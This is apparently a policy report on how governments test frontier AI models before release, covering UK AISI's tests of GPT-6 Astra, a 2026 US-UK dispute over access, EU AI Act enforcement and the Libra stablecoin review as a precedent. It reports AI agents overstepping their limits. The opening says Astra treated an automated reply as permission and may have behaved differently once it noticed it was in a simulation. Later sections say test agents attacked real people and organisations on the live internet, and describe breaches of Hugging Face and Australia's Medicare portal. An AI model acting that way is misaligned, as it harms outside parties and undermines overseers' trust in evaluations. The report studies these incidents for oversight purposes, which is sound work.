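Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. A tester who recorded only whether each model sought permission would have judged Astra the most careful of the three.

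AISI had switched off the filters meant to block this kind of activity. Astra may also have noticed that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. This is a realistic worry, because another agent in a closed AISI test environment identified the institute by name. AISI thinks it possible that Astra would attempt the same kind of activity outside a simulation. A test that found no such activity would also have been hard to interpret. On 9 September OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes its testing of the model, to acknowledge that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

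Companies all over the world use open-source software, so a real attack of this kind could quickly spread across borders. AISI, a foreign institute, found the tendency before release, but it didn't need any particular knowledge of Britain to do so. CAISI could have run the same test, but it no longer publishes its safety reports, so outsiders can't tell whether AISI found something new.

AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began to release the model. As with o1 and Sonnet, governments that took no part in the testing could read the results only after the release had begun.

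### Learning from incidents, and causing them

UK AISI considers information from earlier incidents valuable for testing new models, and it had an incident of its own to draw on. It ran a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 of the runs, agents had acted without permission on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

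A forum could be useful here without running any models if governments used it to pool their records of what AI systems have done, such as what an agent did to Australia's Medicare portal and what happened in Britain's own laboratory. Each government could then test the next model for behaviour that had already caused trouble elsewhere. This would not uncover kinds of failure that nobody had seen before. AISI calls how to find those an urgent and open technical question.

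The incident also shows a risk of adding reviewers. AISI is among the best-funded institutes in the world, and one of its routine tests still reached outsiders. If ten institutes run powerful agents with the safeguards off, all ten have to keep those agents contained.

### A hardened network, and what it took to build

On 1 December AISI reported a second result for Astra and one for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier simulations had contained a planted route for the attacker, but this one did not. The models had to obtain an encrypted form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network, and received no other guidance.

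Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars, compared with 42.6 hours and 429 dollars for the older Astra. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would win 12 in a row only about once in 20 tries, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate in this simulation is probably higher. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected the defences to last at least a few months.

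The network had no security staff to notice the intruder, and AISI had again disabled the model's safeguards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI had intended, although experts had reviewed the design. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre thought the simulation might be better protected than many real companies. The centre urged British organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline. That advice would be just as useful to a bank in Nairobi, but it came when the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra had been out for two weeks.

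Affected countries may have somewhat longer to prepare for open-weight models with similar abilities. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a finding about a closed model gives every government some warning of what downloadable models will soon be able to do.

AISI was looking for dangerous behaviour in new models, while the Network was mostly working out how to measure it, so their results don't show that one institute does better than ten. Nobody has yet given all the Network's members an unreleased model. The members might well have added something to the testing of Astra. AISI's published rates show how the model behaves with its filters off, but not whether those filters would block a harmful request in Telugu or Swahili. Members who speak those languages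 could have tested this, though they would have needed OpenAI's consent, as AISI did. In 2026, even AISI's access to American models came into dispute.

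## The 2026 dispute over which government tests American models first

AISI can test an unreleased American model only if its developer agrees. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. By 11 October the White House had dropped the request. The concern behind the request dated from the spring, when Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model.

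### How other governments learned about Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April and gave it only to selected partners, so they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Banks and governments worldwide run that software.

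Britain knew about Mythos early because Anthropic had let AISI test it. On 15 April the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that AISI had found a substantial jump in the model's ability to attack computer systems. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and a later model, Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

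Financial supervisors seem to have had less access to the model. MLex reported in June that they were seeking more information about frontier models while a growing number of financial firms were getting access to Mythos. A supervisor may therefore have to ask the banks it oversees what Mythos can do. It is unclear whether any supervisor outside the United States could use it directly. The Bank of England wrote to members of parliament about frontier models on 9 July, and the Treasury Committee published the letter as *Correspondence from Bank of England on frontier AI models* (2026).

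What a foreign government knew about Mythos depended on whether its country had an institute that Anthropic trusted or banks that Anthropic had picked as partners, and no procedure required anyone to inform the other governments.

### Who looks first in Washington

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and staff from across the government may take part. One of their purposes is to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", a purpose that a foreign partner is unlikely to share.

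But CAISI was in a weak position to lead. It has no permanent legal standing, and in April the White House had pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, according to SecureWorld. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down the May announcement. Some officials thought Cairncross, who advises the president on computer security, wanted more control over testing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power.

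The executive order of 2 June gave the security agencies a large role. The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified benchmark and after consulting Cairncross and CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks. A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Companies wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials involved in consultation.

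Other trusted partners get the model only after the 30 days, and American agencies help choose those partners. A foreign institute could therefore be a trusted partner at best, and would get the model only after that period.

The government finished the detailed framework by early August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article that draws on Axios. The framework was supposed to set standards for confidentiality and protection against insiders, and to define who counts as a trusted partner. Since the White House has kept it secret, outsiders can't tell whether a foreign government could qualify as one.

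*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers mostly didn't get a preview. A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or confirm that a review took place. In September the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for records about the framework. But Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

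### From the June shutdown to the September request

The first open clash over foreign access came in June, when the directive led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. A member of the House of Lords said on 16 June that the president had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. AISI's early access to Anthropic's models did not keep them available in Britain.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. It had not let AISI test the model, although similar American organisations had access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. A year earlier, Anthropic had said it gave government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's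 *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Anthropic's announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company also said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. Two days after that launch, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested and OpenAI had also submitted for American review. The two reviews were therefore compatible at least once that summer.

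AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He cited the Astra tests as evidence that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models. Mint quotes his statement that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

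AISI can test a range of models and still miss the most dangerous one, because each company decides which of its models to include. Parliament also had trouble getting answers from AISI. On 7 September, Liam Byrne (2026), chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

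Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September and traced it to Cairncross's office. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. It isn't clear when the White House first made the request, or whether it was the reason Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. If he is right, AISI could already use the public versions when the story broke, but it would have lost the chance to influence their release and would have needed the companies' help to test copies without safeguards.

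### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and would again let developers give AISI early access. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it in a speech the next day and credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping ministers and technology executives talk, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. The reversal came two days after a new US task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

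It is unclear exactly what access Britain regained. Of the models AISI was testing, Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it continued to work on OpenAI's models, but not whether it ever received Mythos 5.1.

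Narayan attributed the outcome to "the conversations we've had". When a reporter asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

### The American case for going first

A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

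There is a serious security argument that a model able to find unknown flaws in common software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, so that is the worst time to add places it could leak from. Government testers are a particular concern because they often work with the safeguards off, and AISI had already had an accident of its own.

A government may also want the model for itself. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the real use of the American framework is to give the government a head start, including in offensive hacking, and that a state would want to keep this private. On this view, even a close ally has to wait, because the advantage comes from knowing something others don't.

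The defensive argument is strongest for flaws in widely used products. If American agencies find a flaw in an operating system and its maker releases a fix, British users can install it too, so they lose little by waiting. The argument is weak for systems that exist in only one country, such as Australia's Medicare portal. American agencies have no particular reason to look for flaws in those systems, and may have no right to. Narayan said that two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Until Britain gets a stronger model, it cannot search those systems for the flaws that only the stronger model would find.

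Some American organisations already had Mythos 5.1 when AISI did not. Giving it to one British government laboratory as well would probably have increased the risk of theft only a little. The White House could answer that it can investigate and punish a careless American company much more easily than it can a foreign agency.

Testing in sequence also leaves the second reviewer less time. If a developer plans to launch 40 days after it finishes a model, and American agencies take the full 30 days first, AISI gets 10. If the two work at the same time, both can have 40, as long as the developer agrees. The two countries' institutes worked in parallel in 2024, so the strict order comes from the decision to secure American systems first rather than from technical necessity.

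### The British reply

The British government said in a short statement, quoted by Business Standard, that "these risks do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. Officials otherwise played down the dispute and stressed how closely the two governments were working together.

The statement is true, but it doesn't fully answer the American argument. The White House had proposed to share the models later, so Britain needed to show either that this would be too late or that AISI would find things American agencies would miss. AISI's tests of Astra can't settle the second point while the American agencies keep their findings secret.

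A stronger reply would have started with public access to the results. After CAISI stopped publishing in June, AISI was the main government body still telling the public what American models could do. Withholding models from AISI therefore also withheld information from every country that relied on its reports.

### What each side could win or lose

The US government stood to gain time to repair its systems and control over who held a dangerous tool. It also risked losing a capable second tester that cost it nothing and was much better funded than CAISI. The National Security Agency has far greater resources, but it specializes mainly in intelligence and computer security, so a civilian institute may look for different things.

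For London, the dispute threatened the whole purpose of AISI. Britain has no major AI developer, and it had committed 240 million pounds to the institute in 2025, according to reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. That same week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was presenting Britain at the UN as an "honest broker" that could help write a single set of global principles. Donald Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Britain will find it hard to look independent in that role if its access to models depends on the United States.

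This dependence could also make AISI reluctant to publish bad news about American companies, though there is some evidence against that so far. AISI published its unflattering results for Astra on 28 September, four days after the request became public and before the White House reversed it.

The developers had reasons to want both reviewers. AISI's tests can expose faults while the company can still fix them, and its approval helps reassure foreign customers. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September that working closely with safety institutes in America, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved. But companies also want to launch quickly, and a second review may delay them.

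They also had much more to fear from Washington. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's story, describes a choice between withholding models from AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. In March the Pentagon had already named Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called that designation "Orwellian", but Anthropic still had to fight it in court. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the order's rules on early access could also be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

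Countries with no testing institute took no part in the dispute. They stood to lose AISI's public findings and gained nothing directly from the reversal, which concerned only British access. Britain recovered its position helped by a minister who could lobby Washington, a king who could host a summit, and an institute the companies valued, and a country like Barbados would have found this much harder.

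### Why voluntary access gave way

Formally, the British and American arrangements were equally voluntary, and the White House only made a request. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic complied.

Washington can do more than Britain to a company that refuses. In June it showed that it could make Anthropic withdraw two products at very short notice. It is also a large customer, and its agencies help choose who gets early access to the strongest models. A developer that refuses AISI gives up some useful testing and annoys a friendly government, but it breaks no agreement that Britain could enforce. A company will therefore normally side with its home government, even if it thinks the foreign review is worthwhile.

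A standing forum that relied on developers' consent would have the same weakness. Even with more members or better tests, it could work well for years and then lose access to the one model its members most needed to see, because the home government is most likely to object when a model is unusually dangerous. To prevent this, the home government would have to commit in advance to letting the others test its developers' models, perhaps with a fixed limit on how long it could keep a model to itself. Without that commitment, the other governments would need their own power over the developer, most obviously by making access for their testers a legal condition of selling the model in their markets. Britain's market may be too small for it to insist on this alone, but a group of countries could have more success.

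## The European Union's AI Office as one reviewer for 27 countries

The European Union, with 27 member countries and a single AI Office, comes closest to being such a group. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the Office, has been able to fine developers or cut them off from the EU market. But developers don't have to hand over a model for testing before they sell it. They send documents instead, and the most informative one may arrive after the launch.

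### What a developer must send, and when

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which is the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

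Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The deadline can fall before training ends because developers allocate computing power in advance, according to *Recital 112*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

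The AI Office may learn of a large model months before anyone can use it. But the developer only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so the Office learns little about what the model might do.

In addition to evaluations and incident reports, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires developers to protect the model and its hardware against intruders. Developers must assess and reduce risks "at Union level".

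Article 55 sets no dates for the risk assessment. The safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a timetable for developers that sign the code. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the EU published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

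| Deadline | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing it will | Notifies the Commission |
| Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before launch | Approves its safety framework |
| Within five business days of approving it | Gives the AI Office the framework |
| Before launch | Completes a full risk assessment and decides whether to proceed |
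| By launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Gives the AI Office the model report |
| Within five business days of approving an update | Gives the AI Office the updated model report |

The framework describes how the company handles risk in general, including which results would make it hold a model back. The Office might get the framework only a week before launch, though it may already have one on file from an established developer.

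In the model report, the developer justifies releasing the particular model, states the conditions under which that justification would fail, and gives all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test. The developer also describes the safeguards and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The public gets at most a summary of the report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice.

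### A report at release

The developer's report is due to the AI Office on the day of release, so the Office may have no time to read it before people start using the model. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can come 15 business days later, or about three weeks. Until then, the Office has an interim report that gives the developer's reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risks. American agencies can have the model for 30 days before release, so the Office might receive the full report seven weeks or more after they began testing.

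Under the code, outsiders examine models before release, but the developer chooses them. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access and time, with at least 20 business days for most tests. A developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. AISI could presumably serve as an evaluator, and its findings could then reach the AI Office as part of the model report.

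Developers don't need the AI Office's approval to launch a model. Signatories to the code promise to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they write and apply the criteria themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, but the code leaves that decision to the company.

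The Commission's powers are much stronger once a model is on sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or because the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies. The office can request access to the model through a programming interface, or to the source code. The Commission may then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. If the developer offers safeguards in talks beforehand, the Commission can make them binding. Fines run to 15 million euros or, for companies with worldwide turnover above 500 million euros, 3 per cent of that turnover.

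Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This is doubtful because Article 92's grounds for evaluation don't mention unreleased models, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

The Act also covers open-weight models with systemic risk, though a recall would not work for them.

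### Models that are still in testing

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal during testing, which the definition excludes. The Commission would apply the rules to testing only if a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, a Commission official said. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading could lead to legal battles with the companies.

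The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts a company's internal use of a model in processes essential to providing a product or service to others. A model that writes most of a developer's code might qualify.

The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a five-day limit would have expired on 17 August, 24 days before the company wrote to the Australians. But signatories report to the AI Office and to national authorities in the EU, so even if the code had applied to the breach, it would not have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia.

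### The Board and the scientific panel

Member states take part through the AI Board, where each has one representative. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but Article 92 gives the Board no veto. National authorities also enforce the Act for most other AI systems within their borders (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

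Outside experts take part through a scientific panel of 60 members, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also helped write the code. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission may then designate the model as one with systemic risk, or the Office may evaluate it, and panel members may carry out the evaluation. An alert does not oblige either body to act.

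Developers sit on neither body, although they write the file that the AI Office reads. The panel gives independent scientists a formal way to challenge that file, and the voluntary American arrangement has no equivalent. A foreign government that expects harm cannot formally challenge the file. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules on how the Commission would select outside experts and run an evaluation.

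### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office took on 38 more people to monitor companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to developers and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives "more than thirty" as the total for both subjects, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

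OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. According to Boursorama, such requests come before any formal investigation, though Punto Informatico calls the requests to the two companies an investigation. By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. On 9 October Virkkunen convened the scientific panel and spoke about the summer's incidents. As of early November there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a frontier model under Article 92, fined a developer or asked one to withdraw a model.

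There is also no public account of the AI Office testing a 2026 frontier model before its release. In September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was still building secure facilities for its own tests and would not discuss particular models.

The EU struggled to get access to Mythos. When Anthropic announced the model in April, the AI Office was already in regular contact with the company under the code, but it did not answer when asked whether it had access. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed talks with Anthropic about Mythos. By May, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. OpenAI, by contrast, offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model on its own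 initiative, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. Negotiations took months, and the White House's restrictions on foreign access made them harder. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). That was five months after the first announcement, whereas AISI had published its results within six days of the announcement. The Commission's new powers had taken effect about five weeks before ENISA got access, but it is unclear whether they made a difference.

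Those powers may not have applied to Mythos, since only selected partners had access to it. The Act covers only models that a company places on the EU market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A developer can therefore keep its most powerful model outside the Act by not offering it in the EU.

### What 27 countries gain by pooling

A developer could afford to lose sales in Malta, but losing sales in all 27 countries would be expensive. In the earlier invented example, adding a safeguard cost the home side 2. If omitting it would lose the company more than 2 in European sales, the company will add it, whatever its home regulator thinks. The EU can therefore protect itself without the home government's consent, provided it knows which safeguard to ask for.

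Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the EU AI Office still depends on developers' own ideas of what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She wants a public classification of these choices so that outsiders can at least see them. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies, which could let the Office see a model much earlier.

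In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) proposes combining the EU's legal power with Britain's skill in testing. He points out that AISI can offer technical experts double the normal civil service salary, while the AI Office's specialists work on contracts that must be renewed every year and end after six years.

When one office reviews the developer's file for all 27 countries, the main loss is the evidence each country could gather about its own language and infrastructure. Having fewer reviewers matters less, since 27 regulators reading the same file would all miss what it leaves out. Member states could bring such evidence to the Board, but Article 92 requires the Office to consult the Board only before an evaluation, when the model is probably already in use.

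The US government can also weaken the EU's leverage. The code lets developers remove material from a model report if their own country's national security laws require it. If the US forbade a company to show a model to Europeans, the EU could keep the model off its market but could not inspect it.

### Countries outside the EU

Non-EU countries have no seat on the Board. Because Article 55 concerns risks at Union level, developers would not have to assess a danger that affected only Kenya. The reports are confidential, so the AI Office could not simply forward one to Kenya's government. Kenya would still benefit if a developer sold the same version everywhere, with the safeguards it had added for Europe. Kenya also has a limited way to influence developers through the Network, because signatories must consider the Network's information about risks if the AI Office has endorsed it for that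 purpose.

A developer can also launch elsewhere first. The deadline for the model report depends on the EU launch, so a company could release a model in the United States or India weeks before it had to send the AI Office that report. European officials could learn from what happened there, while people in those countries bore the risk. But keeping the model from European users would not protect a European bank from criminals who used it abroad.

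The EU imposes a standstill on its members' draft technical rules so that other members can object before the rules take effect, but the AI Act requires no similar wait before a model is released. A 30-day wait would give the AI Office time to read the model report before launch, but it would also give companies another reason to launch elsewhere first.

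## Libra: financial supervisors examine a global currency before its launch

The EU can threaten to bar an AI developer from its market, but its strongest powers apply only once a model is on sale. Financial authorities had more influence before launch in the case of Libra, a private digital currency that Facebook announced in June 2019. More than 20 of them examined the plan, and its designers changed it in response. With Mythos in 2026, by contrast, financial supervisors were still asking for information after banks had the model.

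Libra is probably the closest precedent for a joint review of a frontier model. One group of companies planned to offer a single product in many countries at once, and Facebook already had customers in most of them. Some of the worst effects would have fallen on countries with no authority over the project. Libra was easier to examine than an AI model, though, because much of its effect on an economy depended on written rules, such as which assets backed the currency. It also needed exchanges and other financial firms that governments could regulate.

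### What Facebook proposed

Libra was a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer tries to keep its value steady by linking it to other assets. Bitcoin's price moves too much for most people to use it for everyday payments. Libra's value would instead follow a basket of major currencies, and the project would back the coins with a reserve of assets in those currencies.

A Geneva-based association of companies and non-profits would run the system. Facebook's staff had played a large part in designing the system, but according to the Libra Association (2020) the company had no special rights over the other members. The choice of Geneva made the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, the home regulator of a project whose main backer was American.

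### Four groups of reviewers

The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed stablecoins in July 2019, a month after Facebook's announcement, and asked for a full report by October. A&O Shearman's *G7 Working Group Reports on the Impact of Global Stablecoins* (2019) describes the working group behind that report as senior officials from the G7 central banks, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Companies were not members, but the group invited some to a conference.

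The G7 Working Group on Stablecoins argued in *Investigating the impact of global stablecoins* (2019) that no global stablecoin should start operating until its developers had dealt with the risks. It also recommended that one authority lead the oversight of such a coin, with the power to get information promptly and a duty to consult the other authorities. The group had no power over Libra, but the governments behind the group could seriously hinder the project in their own markets.

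FINMA had direct power because the association needed a Swiss licence to run a payment system. The association applied in April 2020. FINMA's *Libra Association* (2020) explains that the regulator had been in close contact with the Swiss National Bank and more than 20 other authorities since its first dealings with the project. The application was still incomplete, so the authorities were examining a design that the association could change.

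Meanwhile, the FSB was working on recommendations for governments on stablecoins in general. Its plan covered cross-border issues and took developing economies into account, according to Financial Institutions News. The FSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations.

American federal regulators were the fourth group. The Federal Reserve was already represented among the G7 central banks, but the United States was an important market for Libra, and the project could hardly succeed without its regulators' consent.

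### What a supervisory college may decide

The Libra Association called the authorities around FINMA a "regulatory supervisory college", according to TokenPost. The term comes from banking, where a supervisory college brings together an international bank's home supervisor and supervisors from other countries where the bank operates. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, describes colleges in its *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) as a way to share information and agree on which risks need attention. Members have also worked together to review the mathematical models that banks use to measure their own risks.

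Colleges do not typically make decisions, according to current BIS guidelines. An earlier BIS paper stresses that colleges do not replace national supervision and that each supervisor keeps its own legal responsibilities.

A central bank in FINMA's group could therefore warn that Libra would draw savings out of its country, but FINMA would decide on the licence under Swiss law. If FINMA ignored the warning, the central bank's government could still refuse to let Libra's exchanges and digital wallets operate in its country. This refusal would help less if people could use a foreign wallet on their phones.

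FINMA convened the group only for this project. The G7 group was also temporary, but it drew on permanent bodies, and its chair, Benoît Cœuré, already led the main international committee on payment systems. This probably helped it publish a detailed report only four months after Facebook's announcement.

### Runs and monetary sovereignty

In September 2019, FINMA said that the management of the reserve, its governance and money laundering needed international coordination (FINMA, 2019). It also wanted the association, rather than the coin's holders, to bear the risks of managing the reserve. These are normal concerns for a financial supervisor, and the G7 group examined them too. But the group went much further in examining how a successful coin would affect countries whose currencies were outside the basket.

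One danger was a run from local banks into Libra. Suppose the banks of a small country hold deposits of 100 and keep 10 of that in cash or in assets they can sell at once. A rumour spreads that one bank is failing, and people use their phones to move 15 into Libra over a weekend. The banks can pay out 10, but they have to borrow or sell assets at a loss to find the other 5. That may bring down banks that were sound before the rumour. People already buy dollars in such a crisis, but with Libra on their phones they could move their money much faster, and the authorities might have no time to intervene.

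The money would also leave the country. Libra's reserve would hold assets in the basket currencies, so some of the savings would end up in the banks and government bonds of the countries that issue those currencies. A regulator in one of those countries could see new deposits at its own banks but no sign of the run abroad.

The other danger was to monetary sovereignty, a country's control over its own money. Central banks raise interest rates to make people save more and borrow less. If people hold 40 per cent of their savings in Libra and the central bank raises rates by 2 percentage points, the increase applies only to the other 60 per cent, so the average return on their savings rises by 1.2 points. The central bank would also earn less from issuing money, so it would have less to pass on to the government.

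Some countries already have this problem because their people use dollars. But as the G7 group pointed out, their governments can at least discuss it with the government that issues the dollar. A private coin would have no issuing government to discuss it with.

The contrast with FINMA's list is some evidence that an international group sees more than a home regulator. It doesn't prove that FINMA missed these effects, because monetary policy isn't FINMA's job and FINMA had itself asked for international help. The worry about sovereignty was also common in public debate. Skevington and Bacina, lawyers who write about digital assets, call it "oft-repeated". The G7 group's main contribution was to work out how the harm would happen and to give the warning the backing of seven large economies.

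No small economy had its own seat in the group, although the IMF has members all over the world. FINMA may have consulted authorities from some small economies, but its announcement of the application named only the Swiss National Bank.

### The redesign of April 2020

Ten months after the first plan, the association published a new one and linked each of the four main changes to a concern regulators had raised.

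| Regulators' concern | Change in the new plan |
|---|---|
| Libra could weaken national currencies and monetary policy | Coins tied to a single currency, alongside the multi-currency coin |
| Criminals could use the network | Only regulated firms at first, with limits later for people who use it without one |
| Unknown operators could take control of the network | No future move to a network that anyone could help run |
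| The reserve could fail in a crisis | Very short-term, low-risk assets and a capital buffer |

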